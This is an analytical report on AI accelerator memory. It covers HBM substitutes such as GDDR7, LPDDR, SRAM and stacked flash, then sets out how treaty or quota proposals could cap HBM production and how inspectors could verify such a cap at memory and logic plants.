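GDDR7 is the newest generation of GDDR, the DRAM used on graphics cards for video games. The chips sit on the circuit board around the processor, so they don't need TSVs or an interposer. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a GDDR7 accelerator that would handle prefill and leave decode to ordinary Rubins. SemiAnalysis describes the CPX as a single logic die in a conventional package, with memory that cost less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. GDDR7 also uses less power, according to Tom's Hardware.

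Nvidia advertised a peak of 30 PFLOP/s for the CPX, but *Rubin CPX* takes that figure to assume sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a model. Without sparsity, the peak is about 20 PFLOP/s. Because the CPX has so much arithmetic and so little bandwidth, it needs about 2,500 tokens at once to reach its break-even point on a 4-bit model, or about 80,000 if the model uses only 8 of 256 experts for each token. In decode with a batch of 64 users, the CPX would manage about 0.5 PFLOP/s, a tenth of what a Rubin could.

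Zhang and colleagues also designed a prefill chip with GDDR memory. In simulations, it was 8% faster at prefill than an H100, and its hardware cost 52% less. However, their single-machine tests used BLOOM-176B, a model that uses all its parameters for every token, so prefill was less limited by memory bandwidth than it would be with a mixture-of-experts model.

Nvidia left the CPX off the roadmap it presented in March 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* suggested that processors from the chip company Groq had replaced it. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said the company had only postponed the idea and might return to it with Feynman, the generation due in 2028, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*. In June, Digital Today reported that industry sources considered GDDR7 inadequate even for prefill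 because real services need more bandwidth and capacity than it offers.

Later reports conflict on whether Nvidia still plans to make the CPX. 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目* reports that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said in September that Nvidia had restarted the project with 168 GB of HBM4 in place of the GDDR7, and would begin production in the first quarter of 2027. In November, HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reported that Nvidia had confirmed the cancellation of the CPX. The GDDR7 version is not about to go into production according to either report.

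The HBM version of the CPX would still save some HBM. Kuo says that its arithmetic rate is close to a standard Rubin's and that Nvidia recommends one CPX for each Rubin. That pair would have 456 GB of HBM, against 576 GB for two Rubins, so the same supply could equip 26% more accelerators. With GDDR7 in the CPX, the pair would need only 288 GB. Kuo estimates that prefill is more than half of all inference work, so a chip that handled prefill well without HBM would greatly weaken a cap.

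Nvidia already sells GDDR7 accelerators for data centres. In 2025 TrendForce's *CPX and Rubin Integration* forecast that Nvidia's use of GDDR7 in 2026 would be mainly in one of these, the RTX PRO 6000. It has 96 GB of memory and suits smaller models.

### Low-power memory

Huawei's 950PR, which probably uses a form of low-power DRAM (LPDDR), shows that such memory works well with slower processors. Huawei gave up less by switching memory than Nvidia would, because the 950PR is slow enough that 1.6 TB/s gives it a lower break-even point than Rubin's. If Nvidia put the same memory on a Rubin, the break-even point would be about 22,000 operations per byte, and most of the arithmetic units would be idle most of the time.

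American companies have chosen LPDDR for its capacity. Qualcomm announced in October 2025 that it would release the AI200, an inference card with 768 GB of LPDDR, in 2026 and a successor in 2027. Intel planned to send customers samples of Crescent Island, a card with 160 GB of LPDDR5X, in the second half of 2026.

Mixture-of-experts models suit these large, slow memories in one respect, because they store many parameters but use few of them for each token. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model takes up 500 GB, and generating each token requires reading 16 GB. A card with Qualcomm's capacity and the 950PR's bandwidth could hold the model and generate up to 100 tokens per second for a single user. Serving many users at once would be harder, because their tokens would use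 different experts and the card would have to read most of the model at every step.

### Memory on the processor itself

SRAM is made of the same kind of transistors as the processor and sits on the same die. It is extremely fast, but it takes up area that could hold arithmetic circuits.

In December 2025 Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion to license its technology and hired most of its main engineers, according to SamMobile (2026). Groq's processor, the LPU, keeps a model's parameters in SRAM. By August 2026 Samsung had the Groq 3 LPU in full production at its Pyeongtaek plant, on a 4 nm process. Each LPU has 500 MB of SRAM, and Nvidia's LPX rack contains 256 of them, according to NVIDIA. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq's LPX to Break Into Inference* puts each chip at 1.2 PFLOP/s, and ServeTheHome gives the rack's totals as 128 GB of SRAM, 40,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 315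 PFLOP/s.

An 8-bit model needs two operations per byte for each token, so an LPU reaches its break-even point with a batch of only four users and can answer each of them very quickly. NVIDIA reports that in a test with Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, the LPX produced 3,400 tokens per second with a context of 100,000 tokens, four times as fast as the nearest competitor. That is presumably the speed of one response, so we can infer little from it about how many users the rack can serve at once.

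LPX does not remove the need for HBM. According to daily.dev, Rubin accelerators still handle prefill and the attention step of decode, which reads the users' KV caches, while the LPUs run the layers that hold most of the parameters. The LPUs can also draft tokens for a larger model. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* reports that each rack also contains 12 TB of DDR5. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* reports that Nebius was the first AI cloud to buy the system.

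Cerebras, another American company, makes each processor from an entire wafer. On 1 December 2026 it and Nvidia announced a service in which Nvidia's GB300 racks handle prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 systems handle decode. The service should be available in Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year, and installation in customers' data centres has begun, according to Nvidia. The companies plan to add the CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027.

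Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) points out that the announcement gives no speeds or customers. Here too, prefill still uses HBM, and the GB300s must send each user's KV cache across a network to the CS-3s. A few long conversations would fill a CS-3's memory. The open model DeepSeek-V3, which has an unusually compact cache, needs about 9 GB for 128,000 tokens, so one CS-3 with nothing else in its memory could hold four conversations of that length.

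### How much logic a one-terabyte model would need

Suppose a company wants to keep a one-terabyte (1,000 GB) model entirely in SRAM. The calculation below leaves out KV caches and defective dies. It assumes that a Groq 3 LPU is as large as Groq's first LPU, about 725 mm², so about 73 fit on a wafer. It also assumes that Rubin has two 800 mm² compute dies, and it ignores Rubin's smaller dies.

| | Rubin (HBM) | Cerebras CS-3 | Groq 3 LPU |
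|---|---|---|---|
| Units needed | 4 | 23 | 2,000 |
| Logic area | 0.006 m² | 1.1 m² | 1.5 m² |
| Logic wafers | 0.12 | 23 | 27 |
| Total bandwidth | 77 TB/s | 483,000 TB/s | 300,000 TB/s |

Holding the model in SRAM takes roughly 200 times as much logic wafer as holding it in HBM. The 23 CS-3 systems would also need a lot of power, up to 620 kW in total at the 27 kW maximum that Voltgrid News gives for each.

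But the LPUs would also do far more work than four Rubins, so for a popular model it is better to compare the work done by each wafer of logic. A wafer of LPUs has a combined peak of about 88 PFLOP/s. A wafer of Rubin dies is enough for about 32 accelerators, which would sustain about 80 PFLOP/s when decoding an 8-bit model in batches of 64 and about 315 PFLOP/s in batches of 256. SRAM therefore needs little or no extra logic if users want fast answers from small batches, but about three and a half times as much if the operator could have used large batches. These figures cover only the work on the model's parameters and assume that the LPUs run at their peak.

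A company therefore needs thousands of users for one model before SRAM makes sense, and even then SRAM could not replace most HBM. By the earlier estimate, HBM demand in 2026 is about 35 billion gigabits, or 4.4 billion GB. Replacing half of that capacity with CS-3s would take about 50 million wafers a year, 12 times TSMC's output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers.

Actual orders are much smaller. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity by 2028. That would power at most about 28,000 CS-3s, whose SRAM could hold about 1,200 copies of a one-terabyte model.

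### Stacked flash memory

Flash, the memory in solid-state drives, is much denser than DRAM and keeps its contents without power. High-bandwidth flash (HBF) stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM dies, so a processor can read from many parts of them at once. In 2025 Sandisk, which is developing HBF, described a first generation with 512 GB and a read speed of 1.6 TB/s per stack. Eight stacks would hold 4 TB and deliver about 12.8 TB/s, or 14 times Rubin's memory capacity at two thirds of its bandwidth.

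Flash is much slower than DRAM to begin each read, and it wears out after a limited number of writes. It suits the parameters of a finished model because the chip reads them in a predictable order and rarely changes them. The KV cache grows with every token, so it would have to stay in DRAM, as would data that change at every training step. Ma and Patterson still consider high-bandwidth flash (HBF) one of the most promising directions for inference hardware, since it could offer ten times the capacity of HBM at similar bandwidth.

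In August 2025, Sandisk planned to ship samples of high-bandwidth flash (HBF) in the second half of 2026 and expected the first inference devices using it in early 2027. Large volumes would presumably take longer, since chip designers have to build processors that can use HBF. HBF stacks also need through-silicon vias (TSVs), so inspectors who counted TSV tools to enforce a cap on HBM would have to determine which product each tool was making.

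### HBM in a cheaper package

SPHBM4, JEDEC's narrower variant of HBM4, uses the same DRAM dies as HBM4, so it is not an alternative to HBM. It differs in its base die, which combines the signals from four data lines into one that runs four times as fast.

With fewer connections, the bumps can be further apart, so an accelerator could use HBM4-class memory on an ordinary substrate, without TSMC's CoWoS packaging. The wires can also be longer, so the stacks don't all have to sit directly against the logic die, and a designer could fit more stacks around one processor.

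Under a volume cap, every SPHBM4 stack would count toward the quota, like any other HBM. SPHBM4 might help companies use the whole quota when packaging would otherwise be the limit. Under a generation freeze, it could help designers make up for slow stacks by adding more of them. Companies would have to design new processors for it, because existing HBM4 accelerators have interfaces built for the wider connection.

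### Software that needs less memory

Developers can also get more work out of the HBM they have, for example by moving stored context into cheaper memory. *Mooncake*, a 2025 paper by Qin and colleagues, describes the system that runs Moonshot's Kimi chatbot. The system keeps old KV caches in the servers' ordinary DRAM and solid-state drives, and runs prefill and decode on separate machines. With it, Kimi handled 115% more requests on one type of Nvidia accelerator and 107% more on another than with Moonshot's previous system.

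For conversations still in progress, RetroInfer keeps most of the cache in ordinary DRAM outside the accelerator and fetches only the parts likely to matter for the next token. In its developers' tests, it decoded up to 4.5 times as fast as ordinary attention, with about the same accuracy.

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, stores most parameters at about 4 bits, so it fits on one 80 GB accelerator instead of the three it would need at 16 bits. Quantization also works for the KV cache. *TurboQuant*, by Zandieh and colleagues (2025), reports no loss of quality with the cache stored at 3.5 bits per number, which takes 78% less memory than 16 bits.

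Model designers can go further by changing how attention works to make the cache smaller. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by Zhao and colleagues (2025), gives DeepSeek-V3's cache as about 70,000 bytes per token, compared with 516,000 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* (2025) uses ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers, which cuts the cache by up to 75% and makes decode up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens.

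Savings of this size could offset a large cut in HBM. The table applies the same formula to the earlier example of eight H100s sharing a 64 GB model, but with half the memory and half the bandwidth per chip.

| | Cache per user | Tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory and bandwidth | 2 GB | 1,508 |
| Half of both | 2 GB | 670 |
| Half of both, with a 75% smaller cache | 0.5 GB | 2,680 |

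The smaller cache more than makes up for the loss. Software would offset less of a cap than this suggests, however, because developers are adopting these methods anyway. DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b already used them before HBM ran short in 2026. A cap would add only the savings that developers would otherwise have put off, and the savings do not simply multiply. For example, an already compact cache leaves less for quantization to remove, and at some point the arithmetic units become the limit.

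These methods mostly help with decoding. They would also speed up reinforcement learning rollouts, but developers would have to check that small quantization errors did not disturb training.

### What would run short instead

The substitutes draw on different supplies, and some could arrive much sooner than others.

| Substitute | What it would use more of | How soon it could grow |
|---|---|---|
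| Memory-saving software | Ordinary DRAM and flash, for stored context | Months; already in use |
| SRAM chips | Logic wafers (4 and 5 nm at present) | About a year for existing designs |
| LPDDR accelerators | Ordinary DRAM and logic wafers | One to two years |
| GDDR7 accelerators | Logic wafers and some ordinary DRAM | One to two years |
| Stacked flash | Flash wafers | 2027 at the earliest, in small volumes |

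These timings are estimates based on recent products. Nvidia had Groq's chip, whose design already existed, in full production eight months after the deal. The original CPX was due about 15 months after its announcement, and Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR little more than a year after the United States restricted HBM.

Using GDDR7 would increase demand for logic wafers the most. The HBM on one Rubin takes up as much DRAM wafer area as 864 GB of DDR5. If GDDR7 were as dense as DDR5, that area would provide enough memory for six CPXs, with a combined peak of 120 PFLOP/s, compared with Rubin's 35. GDDR7 is less dense, so the area would supply fewer CPXs, but even two would exceed Rubin's peak. A cap on HBM alone could leave AI companies with more peak computing power than before for prefill, and perhaps for pretraining if the links between chips were fast enough, as long as the companies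 could get enough 3 nm wafers away from phone makers.

LPDDR would put more pressure on the supply of ordinary memory. A Qualcomm card with 768 GB of LPDDR uses almost as much DRAM wafer area as the HBM on a Rubin, assuming LPDDR is about as dense as DDR5. If makers sold one such card for every Rubin that a cap prevented, the cards would use nearly all the DRAM capacity freed from HBM production, leaving little of it for phones and PCs. AI hardware already competes with phones for LPDDR. Wccftech reports that Nvidia's Rubin platform alone will use more of it in 2027 than Apple and Samsung combined.

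## Treaty and quota proposals: how a memory cap could be written and checked

No published proposal appears to cap HBM itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only two of which would limit how many AI chips companies can make. The paper discusses HBM because only three firms produce it, which would help governments monitor or halt the production of new chips. Anyone drafting a memory cap would have to adapt rules written for whole chips.

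### Quotas on AI chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a "compute quota", a legal limit on the amount of AI compute that manufacturers can produce each year. It would slow the growth of computing power and might give safety research time to catch up. But they call the idea crude and raise four objections:

- Prices would rise, which would hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute.
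- Chipmakers might lose profits, and powerful companies would then keep fighting the quota.
- Companies would invest less in new plants, so output could not recover quickly if governments later wanted more chips.
- Governments would gain no say over who gets the chips, except that high prices would drive some buyers away.

Higher prices and the lack of control over buyers would be problems for an HBM cap too. The objection about profits is weaker for memory, at least in 2026, because a wafer of DDR5 has been earning makers more than a wafer of HBM. Investment would also suffer less, because makers could still build DRAM plants and fill them with ordinary memory. If governments lifted the cap, makers could add the tools for forming vias without waiting years for new plants. But the same plants would help a country that decided to break the agreement.

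Sastry and colleagues were probably right to expect opposition. In July 2026 the chip industry group SEMI warned the Trump administration that intervening in the memory shortage would only make it worse (Constantin, *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*, 2026). SEMI would presumably object more strongly to a policy that reduced supply on purpose.

Sastry and colleagues describe an alternative called a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market prices, then sell or lease them at whatever pace seemed safe. For example, the reserve might review the risks every six months and hold back half of each order until the next review. Chipmakers would still have a reason to build plants, but the reserve would need a lot of money, its chips would lose value as newer ones appeared, and its operators would gain great power.

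A reserve would work less well for memory than for AI chips. Governments could lease out reserved chips for graphics or low-risk AI projects, but an HBM stack is useless until a packaging plant joins it to a processor. Based on the earlier estimates of demand, growth and price, buying half of the HBM made in 2027 would cost about $100 billion.

### The two proposals with production limits

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes production quotas as one part of a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping large training runs. Governments would first define a high-performance AI chip by its compute density, memory bandwidth or benchmark scores. They would then agree on quotas for each country or bloc and license manufacturers to produce up to a set amount. A company that exceeded its quota could lose its licence, pay fines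 or lose access to chipmaking tools.

Under this proposal, governments could use memory bandwidth to decide which chips count, but they would not ration bandwidth itself. If they used only this test, they would miss some powerful chips, including Nvidia's original Rubin CPX, which uses graphics memory.

The proposal is modeled partly on OPEC's oil quotas and on the yearly production quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate use. The drug approach would be hard to apply to HBM. Regulators can estimate how much of a painkiller hospitals need, but about 90% of HBM goes into AI chips, so governments would first have to decide how much AI they wanted.

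The other proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put nearly all AI chips under inspection. Several of its articles bear on memory:

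- Monitoring of new chips would begin when plants make the HBM and the logic dies, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly.
- A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could.
- The treaty's Executive Council could limit the total number of AI chips made each year.
- The treaty would restrict research on making better AI chips "or chip components".

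The research restriction comes closer to a generation freeze than anything else in either proposal. It would probably cover work on hybrid bonding for HBM, but officials would decide whether to ban a given project or only supervise it. Makers could also keep producing any generation they had already developed.

Scher and colleagues would let chip production continue under the treaty so that people can keep the benefits of existing AI. They treat a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case governments cannot monitor production or prevent smuggling. The annual limit has the narrower purpose of stopping a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty. It would allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion".

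Even so, the limit could cut shipments deeply. If chips last four years, replacing a quarter of the world's 70 million TB/s each year would take 17.5 million TB/s, a third of what companies shipped in the latest year. The limit would be tighter at first, since most of these chips are too new to need replacing.

A memory cap would not suit this treaty's main goal very well. The treaty is meant to prevent the training of new models while letting people keep using existing ones, and scarce memory bandwidth slows text generation much more than pretraining. The same problem affects a clause letting inspectors restrict a chip's memory bandwidth to separate permitted use from banned training. Restricting the bandwidth between chips, which the treaty also allows, would work better, because training needs much more of it than inference does, as Scher and colleagues note.

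### Who would have to agree

More recent American proposals limit how companies use their chips. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring AI companies to use, for example, 70% of their compute to serve outside users and 25% for published safety work. They think the US government could start pacing AI development with almost no preparation. A production cap would take longer to have much effect, because existing chips would stay in use.

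International agreement looks distant. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be possible. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

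An HBM quota allocated according to current output is the kind of deal Salib expects China to refuse. Almost all of the quota would go to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and CXMT would have to stay small. But Chinese negotiators have already asked the United States to relax its HBM controls, so a treaty could give China legal imports in exchange for a limit on CXMT. MIRI's draft contains a similar bargain, since chip sales between members would be approved by default and sales to outsiders refused by default.

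### What a quota should count

Suppose a quota lets makers produce one million of Rubin's 12-high HBM4 stacks, each with 36 GB of capacity and 2.4 TB/s of bandwidth. Governments could write this limit as 36 million GB, one million stacks or 2.4 million TB/s. The table shows how much makers could produce under each version if they switched to a different stack. It assumes that HBM4E has 4 GB dies and runs at 4 TB/s, the top speed of SK Hynix's samples.

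| Stack | Total bandwidth under a cap on bits (million TB/s) | Total capacity and bandwidth under a cap on stacks (million GB; million TB/s) | Total capacity under a cap on bandwidth (million GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-high HBM4 | 2.4 | 36; 2.4 | 36 |
| 8-high HBM4 | 3.6 | 24; 2.4 | 24 |
| 8-high HBM4E | 4.5 | 32; 4.0 | 19 |
| 12-high HBM4E | 3.0 | 48; 4.0 | 29 |
| 16-high HBM4E | 2.3 | 64; 4.0 | 38 |

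A cap on bits would encourage makers to build short, fast stacks. With 8-high HBM4E, they could supply 88% more bandwidth without exceeding the cap. Under a cap on the number of stacks, they could supply 67% more bandwidth and 78% more capacity with 16-high HBM4E.

A cap on bandwidth would come closest to limiting usable compute for text generation. Capacity would grow by only about 7% with these products, but makers could add more within the quota by selling tall stacks that run slowly. A million 16-high HBM4E stacks at 2.4 TB/s each would stay within the quota and hold 64 million GB, which would let each accelerator serve longer conversations or more users.

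Bandwidth is also the hardest of the three to measure. An inspector can count stacks and read the capacity of each, but the speed of a stack depends on how the customer runs it. A Samsung HBM4 stack would count as 2.4 TB/s at the speed Nvidia uses in Rubin and 3.3 TB/s at the stack's top speed. The quota should count each stack at the fastest speed at which it passes its tests, or customers could buy stacks counted as slow and run them faster.

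Regulators have some experience with bandwidth limits. In a letter to the US Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) listed memory bandwidth among four "observable, auditable parameters" that the department already uses to control AI chips. These controls require officials to check the specifications of one product at a time. To enforce an annual quota, they would also need to know how many stacks of each type every maker had produced.

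Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to base a pause on the number of arithmetic operations. They recognise that memory speed affects what a computer can do in practice, but consider memory measures too complex and variable to trigger a pause. Their choice partly reflects a different purpose, because their system is meant to stop individual training runs above a threshold, and the number of operations is a better measure of a run's size.

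A memory cap would not directly limit peak compute, whatever unit it was written in. A million stacks could equip 125,000 accelerators with eight each or 250,000 with four each. With four stacks, each accelerator would have half the memory and bandwidth, but the larger group would have twice the total peak compute.

### Combining a cap with a freeze

A government could combine a volume cap with a generation freeze. The next table shows how much makers could still gain by changing their stacks, starting from the same million 12-high HBM4 stacks. It assumes they can make 8-high to 16-high stacks and run HBM4E dies at a lower speed.

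| | No freeze | No more than 12 layers | No more than 2.4 TB/s per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on bits: extra bandwidth | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Cap on stacks: extra bandwidth | 67% | 67% | none |
| Cap on stacks: extra capacity | 78% | 33% | 78% |

A limit on layers per stack adds nothing to a cap on bits, because taller stacks use more of the quota without supplying more bandwidth. Makers who wanted to get the most bandwidth from their quota would choose shorter stacks anyway.

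If a cap counts stacks, manufacturers could add memory without using more of the quota by putting more layers in each stack. A limit of 12 layers would cut the possible gain in capacity from 78% to 33%. The remaining gain would come from denser dies, and a government could prevent that too by limiting each stack's capacity instead of its height.

To strengthen a cap on bits, a government could limit the bandwidth of each stack in proportion to its capacity. The two rules would together limit total bandwidth:

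total bandwidth = total capacity × bandwidth per GB

Rubin's stacks provide about 67 GB/s for each GB. If that ratio were the maximum, a 24 GB stack could run at 1.6 TB/s at most, and 36 million GB of HBM could supply at most 2.4 million TB/s. Makers would gain nothing from shorter stacks except slightly better yields. Inspectors would still have to test the stacks' speed, but could do so on samples of each product, an assumption already built into the US rule on bandwidth density.

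### Where inspectors could count

Inspectors could check a production cap by counting memory stacks with existing methods, so the cap does not depend on the least mature technology in compute governance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and finds that the ones most useful for treaties, such as meters built into chips, are also the furthest from being ready. It cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

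Counting at the plant also avoids searching for chips later. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located data centres holding only 15% of the total. They expect hidden chips to be the first weak point of an agreement as a violation comes to require less compute.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey, lists the main tools for monitoring chip plants: human inspectors, cameras, interviews with employees, inventory audits and records of each component's movements. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity data to check whether a plant has shut down. But these remote methods would not reveal whether a working memory plant was making DDR5 or HBM.

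Inspectors would have to work inside the plants, because HBM stacks are too small for them to rely on watching the gates. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles that left certain factories. A missile needs a large truck, but a million bare HBM stacks, enough for 125,000 Rubin GPUs, would take up less than 100 litres. Inside the plants, inspectors could count at several points.

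The earliest is the forming of through-silicon vias, which a DDR5 line cannot do without extra machines. Inspectors could see those machines arrive or check their suppliers' sales records. They could then estimate output from the number of wafers that go through the via tools:

stacks = wafers with vias × dies per wafer × share of dies that end up in good stacks ÷ (layers − 1)

The formula subtracts one layer because the top die has no vias. For 10,000 wafers with about 500 dies each, it gives:

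| Share of dies in good stacks | 8-high stacks | 12-high stacks | 16-high stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 357,000 | 227,000 | 167,000 |
| 70% | 500,000 | 318,000 | 233,000 |

Stack height strongly affects the number of stacks but barely affects the total amount of memory. With 3 GB dies and a 50% yield, all three heights give 8.0 to 8.6 million GB, so via capacity is a good check on a cap written in bits. The main weakness of this check is that makers keep their yields secret. A maker that claimed a 50% yield and achieved 70% could hide two stacks for every five it declared. Inspectors would also have to follow the wafers to tell HBM from stacked flash.

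Most HBM wafers have bumps on both sides. Patel and colleagues name two companies, Camtek and Onto, whose optical tools check these bumps for defects. Inspectors could use the tools' records as a second count of the wafers.

Inspectors could use records from bonding machines to check how many dies go into each stack. At Samsung and Micron, the machine's log should contain one bond per layer. SK Hynix bonds all the layers at once, but a machine still has to place each die first. Bonding would therefore be the best production step at which to enforce a layer limit. Few companies make the machines, and the machines need regular servicing, as Hanmi's dispute with SK Hynix showed. Governments could require service engineers to report how many machines each plant uses. A memory maker might still hide some output by running older, slower machines at an undeclared site.

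Counting base dies is the simplest way to check a cap written in stacks, because every stack has exactly one, whatever its height. TSMC supplies base dies to memory makers other than Samsung, so inspectors could compare its shipments with the number of stacks those makers report. Samsung makes its own, so inspectors would have to inspect its logic lines too. Samsung also uses the 4 nm process for its base dies to make Groq's processors, so inspectors would need to tell the wafers apart.

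Makers already test every finished stack, and the test records could give inspectors their most complete information. The records should list the number of stacks and the capacity and speed of each, so they would work for a cap in any of the three units. Inspectors could check the records by independently testing a random sample of stacks.

The easiest way to cheat would be to record good stacks as failures. If a plant started a million stacks and falsely reported that 30% had failed, the supposed failures could equip 37,500 Rubins. MIRI's draft would count defective finished chips as working until officials certify their destruction, and would bar anyone from salvaging their parts without permission. Governments could apply the same rules to memory stacks.

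At the packaging plant, inspectors could match the stacks that arrive with the stacks mounted beside processors, much as the US export rule requires for some sales to China. TSMC does most of this packaging, so inspectors would have few sites to visit. Counting stacks only at these plants would be unreliable, since a memory maker could send undeclared stacks to another company. SPHBM4 would make checking harder because more packaging plants could use it.

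Inspectors would also need access in China. Patel and colleagues describe a supply chain there, in addition to CXMT, that is linked to Huawei. In this chain, XMC makes HBM wafers and SJSemi packages them. The chain was still at research scale in August 2025, but Huawei planned to expand it. A treaty that named only today's large producers would not cover such companies.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that manufacturers at all plants record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping data. For HBM, inspectors could also compare the counts of vias, bonds, base dies and tests with each other. To hide stacks, a maker would have to falsify these records by matching amounts, including some that belong to other companies.

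### Counting accelerator dies instead

Inspectors would see fewer physical signs of a changeover at a logic plant than at a memory plant. A memory maker has to install extra tools to turn a DDR5 line into an HBM line, whereas TSMC mainly has to change the masks, the patterned plates that print a design onto the wafer, to switch a 3 nm line from phone chips to accelerators. Al Ramiah and colleagues include masks on their list of items to track, and inspectors could use them to count the wafers made for each design.

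They would then have to decide which designs were accelerators. Scher and colleagues think this is easy for current chips, which have large amounts of HBM and special circuits for multiplying matrices. However, the HBM is not yet attached when the die leaves the logic plant. An HBM cap would also encourage designers to use other memory, which would make large amounts of HBM a less reliable sign of an AI chip. Inspectors might need to examine the chip designs, and Apple or Nvidia would be reluctant to show them to a foreign government.

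Logic production has the advantage of being even more concentrated than HBM production. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that only two or three plants probably supported the process behind most AI chips. Inspectors would have to visit more companies and countries to count HBM, but the check at each plant would be simpler.

An inspector at the logic plants could also count Huawei's 950PR, Groq's LPU and any future accelerator with graphics memory, none of which would fall under an HBM quota.
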